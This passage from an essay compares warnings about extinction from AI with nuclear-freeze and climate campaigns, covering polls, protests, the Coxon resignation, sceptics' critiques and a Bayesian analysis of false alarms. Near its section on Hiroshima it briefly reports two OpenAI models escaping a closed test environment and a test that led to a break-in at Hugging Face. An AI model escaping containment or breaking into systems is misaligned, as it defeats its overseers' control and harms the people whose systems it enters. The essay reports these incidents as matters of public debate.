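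The evidence that the freeze movement influenced Reagan is strongest for his change in tone. His national security adviser later admitted that the White House had seen the freeze as a threat to Reagan's re-election, and the timing of the change is consistent with that. The movement had much less influence on the terms of the treaty. Even on a generous reading, the credit belongs to the whole campaign, including its petitions and referendums, and we can't tell how much of the effect came from frightening people.

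### Fatalism and the 1.5°C target

Mann claims that talk of climate doom makes people fatalistic and that fatalism makes them do less. A survey showing that fatalists do less would be relevant only to the second claim, and it could not establish that fatalism was the cause.

If a survey found that 10 per cent of fatalists and 30 per cent of everyone else had written to a politician about the climate, fatalism might have stopped people from writing, or people who didn't want to write might have adopted fatalism as an excuse. Sandman and Valenti saw the latter in the nuclear case, where feeling powerless suited people who preferred not to think about the bomb. Writing might also make people more hopeful. Or a third trait, such as a general sense of control over one's life, might explain both, since Fiske links that sense to activists' political confidence. Surveying the same people repeatedly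 could show whether fatalism rises before activity falls.

One set of climate surveys did track responses to a frightening event, the 2004 release of *The Day After Tomorrow*, a disaster film in which a sudden change in the climate devastates the northern hemisphere. Anthony Leiserowitz, whose account appears in The State of SIE, surveyed Americans one week before the release, three weeks after it and four months after it. He found that the film had affected viewers' beliefs about climate change, their sense of the risk, what they intended to do and how they intended to vote. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that images of catastrophe generally paralyse people. But viewers had chosen to see the film, and may have been easier to influence than other people.

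The 1.5°C target went wrong as a warning in a different way. *Notes from the other existential risk* credits it with focusing attention and giving advocates a standard to hold governments to, even though the public mistook it for a single cliff edge, when the effects of crossing some of the real thresholds unfold over thousands of years. The paper also describes the trouble campaigners had after 2024 passed 1.5°C, but this is a practitioner's account and does not measure how many people gave up.

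The image of a cliff also made it harder to discuss what to do if prevention partly failed. For years campaigners treated adaptation to a warmer world as defeatism. Al Gore dismissed it as a kind of laziness in 1992 but had changed his mind by 2008. The same practitioner sees a similar problem in arguments over when artificial general intelligence will arrive, since there may be no single day on which AI turns from safe to dangerous.

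### Protests and polls about AI

In February 2026, about 300 people came to a London protest held by PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on the risk of extinction from AI. It was the group's biggest protest so far. Around the same time, a petition with more than 1,800 signatures stopped a proposed data centre in one small Pennsylvania town. More than 800 groups in 49 American states were organising against data centres in 2026, and local opposition blocked or delayed about $130 billion of construction in the first three months of the year.

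These numbers exaggerate the difference in commitment, because signing a petition takes a minute and a march takes most of a day. The residents also had an easier task. They wanted to stop one project, and people nearby had the power to stop it, whereas PauseAI needs rival companies and governments to agree. The contrast fits the British trial in which environmental harms motivated people far more than extinction did, but what each group demanded may explain it as much as the danger each group feared. The residents were also objecting to electricity bills, water use and noise rather than to AI itself, and a developer can meet those objections by building somewhere else.

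Extinction warnings have done better with politicians. A team of three at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures in public. Under Witte's model, one reason may be that legislators have much higher self-efficacy than ordinary readers, because a legislator who takes the warning seriously can propose a law or vote for one. However, politicians risk little by giving public support, and the British government's promised AI bill has stalled.

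The wider public has shown little interest. Trippenbach and colleagues found that few people searched online for "AI extinction", even after the 2023 statement and the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots.

Polls give a less clear picture, and two claims about them conflict. Trippenbach and colleagues say that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60 per cent. Another account, which credits the Seismic Foundation, says it fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. The foundation's survey, published in *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), cannot have measured that fall by itself, because all its interviews, with about 2,000 people in each of five countries, took place in June 2025. The 67 per cent would have to come from an earlier poll, and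 the drop would mean something only if both polls had asked the same question in the same countries.

The researchers who called concern steady include Seismic staff and cited this survey, so they are unlikely to have overlooked a collapse. But their claim has a similar weakness, because it compares Seismic's survey of five countries with a 2023 survey by a British government department. Neither claim establishes a trend, and the safest reading is that around 60 per cent of people tell pollsters they are concerned.

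People can also express concern about AI when asked without it being one of their main worries. In Seismic's survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. The same is true of experts. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Yet Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk when asked the open question "What worries you most about AI?", though more mentioned controlling future systems. These results are compatible, since someone can believe there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and still worry most about how people misuse AI today.

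### The Coxon resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post that spread widely online. He warned that AI was on course to cause human extinction soon. Evan Hubinger, a researcher still at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

Much of the published commentary was scornful. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous" and complained that people who predict extinction never explain how it would happen. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blamed the AI industry for the extinction story. Lind (2026) likened the warnings to panic over Covid in the headline *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*.

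The blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) accepted that AI poses real dangers but warned that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that Pinker's public writing on AI had been "dishonorable".

This was certainly a backlash, but columnists' reactions are poor evidence of what their readers thought. Pinker had been sceptical in print since 2018, so Coxon did not make him a sceptic. Hamiel wrote about the resignation reluctantly, because it stayed in the news. The columns show that a blunt warning attracts both attention and ridicule, but not how many people it convinced or repelled.

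### False alarms

Three days after Hamiel's article, the political scientist John Mueller offered a historical reason for ignoring such warnings. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), he recalls that in 1979 the eminent scholar Hans Morgenthau thought a nuclear world war was coming and wrote, "I do not believe that anything can be done to prevent it." In 1982 Jonathan Schell's bestseller *The Fate of the Earth* told readers that they would soon have to choose between extinction and getting rid of nuclear weapons, but neither happened. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) has a longer list of warnings, from nuclear war through pollution, overpopulation and global warming to AI.

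*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) takes its title from a 1959 comic song about nuclear holocaust. Pinker discusses the song alongside *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write, in which an AI exterminates humanity with biological weapons in 2030. When the scenario was published, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for such powerful AI to arrive, though their median estimates were later. Pinker points out that 2027 was six weeks away when he was writing.

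The usual reply is that survival does not refute a forecast that put the risk well below certainty. Bayes' rule shows how far survival should count against such a forecast. Someone might think a forecaster who sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction in the next decade and a sceptic who sees a 0.1 per cent chance are equally likely to be right. The forecaster gives survival a probability of 0.9, and the sceptic gives it 0.999. If humanity survives the decade, that person's belief in the forecaster should fall from 50 per cent to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999), or about 47 per cent. If the forecaster had said 90 per cent, it would fall to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.999), or about 9 per cent. The table extends this to four decades, roughly the time since Schell's book, for forecasters who repeat the same figure each decade.

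| Forecast risk per decade | Belief at the start | After one quiet decade | After four quiet decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 47% | 40% |
| 90% | 50% | 9% | 0.01% |

Morgenthau's prediction resembles the bottom row, and four decades of peace between the superpowers are strong evidence against it. They are much weaker evidence against a forecast of a 10 per cent danger per decade. It would take about 22 peaceful decades to reduce belief in that forecast to 9 per cent. For the same reason, long lists of failed prophecies prove less than they seem to. If each of Palladium's four older dangers had independently carried a 10 per cent chance of ending civilisation, the chance of escaping all four would still have been 66 per cent.

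Mueller anticipates this defence and mocks it. If humanity is still here in ten years, he writes, the people who gave a 10 per cent chance of extinction will announce that they were "90 percent right". They would be wrong to claim success, since a decade without extinction would slightly lower their credibility. But Mueller has found a real weakness, because it is almost impossible to discredit a low-probability forecast by waiting, and harder still if the forecast has no date. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three without giving a date. A sceptic can fairly ask such forecasters what they expect to see in the next two or three years.

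Audiences may not do this arithmetic. A listener who remembers "10 per cent" as "they said we would all die" will treat a decade without catastrophe as proof that the warning was wrong. Coxon's talk of imminent death is most at risk of this, because people will be able to check it soon.

Survival can also result from the warning. Computer engineers spent years fixing the millennium bug, and when little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary. Mueller takes the peaceful end of the Cold War as a sign that the international system was stable all along. But if Wittner is right about Reagan and Gorbachev, people who had taken warnings like Schell's seriously helped bring about that peaceful end.

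## Where AI differs from climate change and nuclear war

### Companies that announce the danger

Climate campaigners could accuse oil companies of a cover-up because the companies hid or disputed the harm their products caused. AI companies, by contrast, publicly warn that their products are dangerous, and the heads of three of them signed the 2023 extinction statement. Listeners may therefore mistake a warning that AI could kill everyone for advertising, because AI's makers say the same thing.

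The computer scientist Cal Newport had just read an Anthropic report about AI systems that might improve themselves beyond human control when he described AI companies' warnings about their own products as "doom trolling". His June 2026 article in The New York Times, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, compares them to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, but that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport argues that if the companies believe their products could destroy humanity, they should stop and try to stop everyone else. If they don't believe it, he argues, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He suggests that consumers respond with ridicule.

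After Coxon's resignation, the accusation spread that extinction warnings are a sales pitch. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) presents them as a bid for investment. Michael Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) is milder, accepting that the risks may be real but arguing that a warning can advertise a product whatever the speaker intends. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar stock market listings, and describing a technology as able to end civilisation makes it sound valuable enough to justify that price. Ball blames the industry for setting the terms of the debate, and journalists for assuming that the people who make AI must know best. He also thinks the companies have come to believe their own story, in which case they are not simply lying to sell a product.

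Many of the people who warn of extinction have little to gain financially from doing so. Ball himself mentions Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which appeared in 2014, before OpenAI existed. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Coxon resigned about two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest, according to *多位AI研究人员警告人工智能可能带来灭绝风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. He also said that senior colleagues sound calmer in the press than in private, which would be odd if they were running a scare campaign. Drake Thomas, who still works at Anthropic, said he would give up all his equity for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) raises the question of whether he will still feel that way when the company goes public, which is fair but doesn't apply to people who have already left.

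Newport's dilemma also omits a third position, since someone can believe in the danger, expect rivals to continue if one company stops, and want rules that bind them all. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Newport wants AI companies to talk like ordinary consumer businesses and explain the benefits of their products. But a company that did so while privately fearing a catastrophe would be doing what the oil companies did.

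In Witte's model, one way people get rid of fear is to decide that the warner is manipulating them. With AI, people have real grounds for suspicion, so researchers can't assume that a suspicious listener is avoiding the subject. Distrust also doesn't always prevent concern. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47 per cent gave both answers. The poll also found that 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. People can reject the companies and still accept the warning, which strengthens the case for leaving the warning to speakers who don't work for the companies.

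### Fewer people to persuade

AI is closer to nuclear weapons than to climate change in how few actors it involves. Stopping climate change requires billions of emitters to change. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that AI depends, at least for now, on a handful of laboratories and a dozen or two states, which may make the problem easier.

The small number of actors should raise response efficacy for an ordinary reader, since an agreement among a few governments could work, but it lowers self-efficacy. A person who worries about the climate can fly less or insulate a house, and feel useful even though one household makes no measurable difference. People have no comparable way to reduce the risk from AI at home. People in the surveys that Trippenbach and colleagues describe saw technological change as something that happens to them.

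Climate campaigners' advice to begin with personal habits is poorly suited to AI, but the nuclear freeze campaign offers a useful model. It gave people petitions and ballots to put pressure on the few governments that mattered. Local opposition to data centres has given people a similar way to influence AI. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction in the summer of 2026. Restricting data centres could slow AI, but it doesn't make the systems safer.

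The advantage of having few actors may not last. The practitioner quotes researchers at GovAI, an institute that studies AI policy, who argue that controlling development becomes harder as more developers appear. The researchers want societies to prepare for powerful AI as well as try to limit it.

A reader may also doubt that China would keep an agreement. The practitioner says climate campaigners dismissed China too early, and notes that it now makes more than 80 per cent of the world's solar panels. This is only partly reassuring, because China gained an export industry from solar power, while holding back on AI gives a country nothing to export. Arms control is a closer precedent, since each side accepted limits in exchange for limits on the other.

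### Hiroshima and the break-ins of 2026

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people who warned about nuclear war could draw on memories of Hiroshima and of bombed cities, while people who warn about AI have nothing similar. They also credit people who remembered the Second World War with building the movement that produced nuclear treaties and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

These memories explain less about public fear of nuclear war than they seem to. *The Day After* was an American broadcast, and the war had not destroyed any cities on the American mainland. Memories of 1945 also don't explain why fear peaked in 1982, or why most Americans seldom worried about a weapon whose effects they knew. Remembering a disaster may help people picture the danger without giving them a reason to act.

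The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki may have mattered more to leaders than to the public. *AI Hiroshima (Does A Vivid Example Of Destruction Forestall Apocalypse?)*, an essay on an online forum, suggests that it made nuclear war less likely because anyone considering an attack understood what it would do. The author offers this as a guess, and asks whether a disaster that humanity survived could make an AI catastrophe less likely in the same way.

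In the summer of 2026, two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed test environment, and an OpenAI test led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many people treated the Hugging Face incident as a warning shot.

After the Hugging Face incident, people were shocked, then heard that the testers had deliberately switched off the guardrails, and then the news moved on. The climate practitioner had expected the shock to fade. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 produced no political change in proportion to the problem. The practitioner draws on the writer Roman Krznaric, who thinks rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas ready to replace what has failed. AI governance has plenty of ideas but lacks a broad movement.

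But interest in the danger did return. In September, Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Lichtenberg. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn only 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed, because most Americans had turned against data centres by the spring of 2026. If so, the practitioner was right that a movement matters, even one that began with other grievances.

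The wording had changed too, although Lichtenberg calls the two posts nearly identical. Leike complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", while Coxon said AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon's blunter warning spread much further, but that doesn't show that viewers believed it. Lichtenberg notes that a claim can come to seem plausible simply because people keep encountering it.

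The 2026 incidents were also easier to dismiss than the destruction of Hiroshima, which no sceptic could call publicity. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, treats stories of escaping AI agents as publicity that impresses investors, and a sceptic can say the same of a break-in during a test.

### Degrees of warming and degrees of probability

Even after warming passes 1.5°C, campaigners can say that every fraction of a degree matters, because 1.6°C does less damage than 1.7°C. This supports Mann's case against doomism, since people who have missed a target still have something to save and can still affect the outcome.

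Only the second point applies to extinction. Extinction has no partial outcome comparable to limiting warming to 1.6°C, but people can still change its probability. If a treaty reduced the chance of extinction from 10 to 9 per cent, it would save an average of 80 million of the roughly 8 billion people alive today, about as many as died in the Second World War. A person who thinks extinction is likely therefore still has a reason to act, as Thomas recognised when he offered to trade his shares for a reduction of one percentage point in the risk.

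Scientists can measure the planet's temperature, but they cannot measure whether a law has reduced the risk of extinction from AI from 10 to 9 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares a 10 per cent estimate to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. The comparison explains why such estimates alarm people outside the laboratories, and why progress may not reassure them. Halving the risk would be a huge achievement, yet few people would board a plane with a one-in-twenty chance of crashing. Campaigners therefore need visible successes, such as a new law or a successful referendum.

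AI could also cause terrible harm short of extinction. The safety researcher Paul Christiano, quoted by Axios, wrote that "most people could die" if humanity permanently lost control of superintelligence. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know the odds of literal extinction but saw several ways for AI to go badly.

In their 2024 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay *Today's AI Threat*, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail far from the fighting. The two expect AI to disrupt global systems in similarly uncertain ways, and say disinformation and political polarisation are already doing so. The analogy changes the kind of harm people picture more than its possible scale, since a severe nuclear winter could kill billions.

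Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack worry that treating AI like a nuclear attack will revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. AI companies show signs of this thinking. If whoever builds superintelligence first will decide everyone's fate, people who trust their own company more than its rivals have a reason to hurry. Huxiu describes insiders who see falling behind as a moral danger. Salon (2024) argues that people who feared extinction also popularised the goal of AGI and helped start the race. Frightening warnings may have spurred some of their audience to build the technology they feared, whereas critics usually worry that such warnings will paralyse people.

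Treating catastrophe as a matter of degree could make smaller disasters seem acceptable. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) asked experts whether studying limited nuclear wars, which might not cause nuclear winter, makes the use of nuclear weapons more likely. A company could similarly present a limited loss of control over AI as acceptable. To avoid this, campaigners can describe a range of possible harms without suggesting that any of them is safe to risk.

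### Experts, benefits and time

When Mann tells doomers they have the science wrong, he can point to broad agreement among climate scientists. AI researchers have no such agreement about extinction. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, told Fortune (2023) that talk of an extinction event was harmful to practical policy work. Hinton, an investor in Cohere, said in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. That same week, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the idea of extinction by 2030 in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), though he credited Coxon with revealing what people inside the companies think.

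Mann's factual objection to doomism does not apply to AI, because there is no settled body of science that either pessimists or sceptics could be shown to have misread. Some of the evidence is also private, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out, because laboratories work with new models weeks before the public sees them.

The lack of agreement may matter more to politicians than to the public. The climate practitioner thinks that scientific consensus reassured policymakers, but that telling the public how many scientists agreed did little to engage them. Americans still divided over climate along party lines despite the consensus, and they may be starting to divide over AI in a similar way. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while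 the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. The warnings evidently did not cause widespread disbelief in either group, but they may have persuaded only liberals.

AI's potential benefits make it harder to persuade people to support restraint. The practitioner observes that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, whereas AI companies promise medical and scientific advances. Fossil fuels have brought enormous benefits too, but campaigners could offer the same heat and electricity from another source. Those who want to ban superintelligence can promise some of the expected benefits from less powerful AI, but not all of them.

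Many people seem to want AI's benefits at a slower pace. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47 per cent wanted AI companies to slow down, and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it. People who warn about AI will therefore have more persuading to do if they ask for a ban than if they ask for safety tests, which most people already support.

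The time available may be the hardest difference to overcome. Newman's advice to be patient draws on solar power, which took about fifty years to become cheap. Coxon said people building AI fear that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If they are right, campaigners can't wait for a scientific consensus or spend decades building relationships with politicians. The nuclear freeze is a more useful precedent because it grew from one researcher's proposal into a mass movement in about two years.

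A short deadline can make a warning feel more personal, since listeners expect to be alive when the danger arrives. In Witte's model, this raises perceived susceptibility, which makes it more urgent to give people something they can do. A short deadline also means that a false alarm would be exposed sooner.
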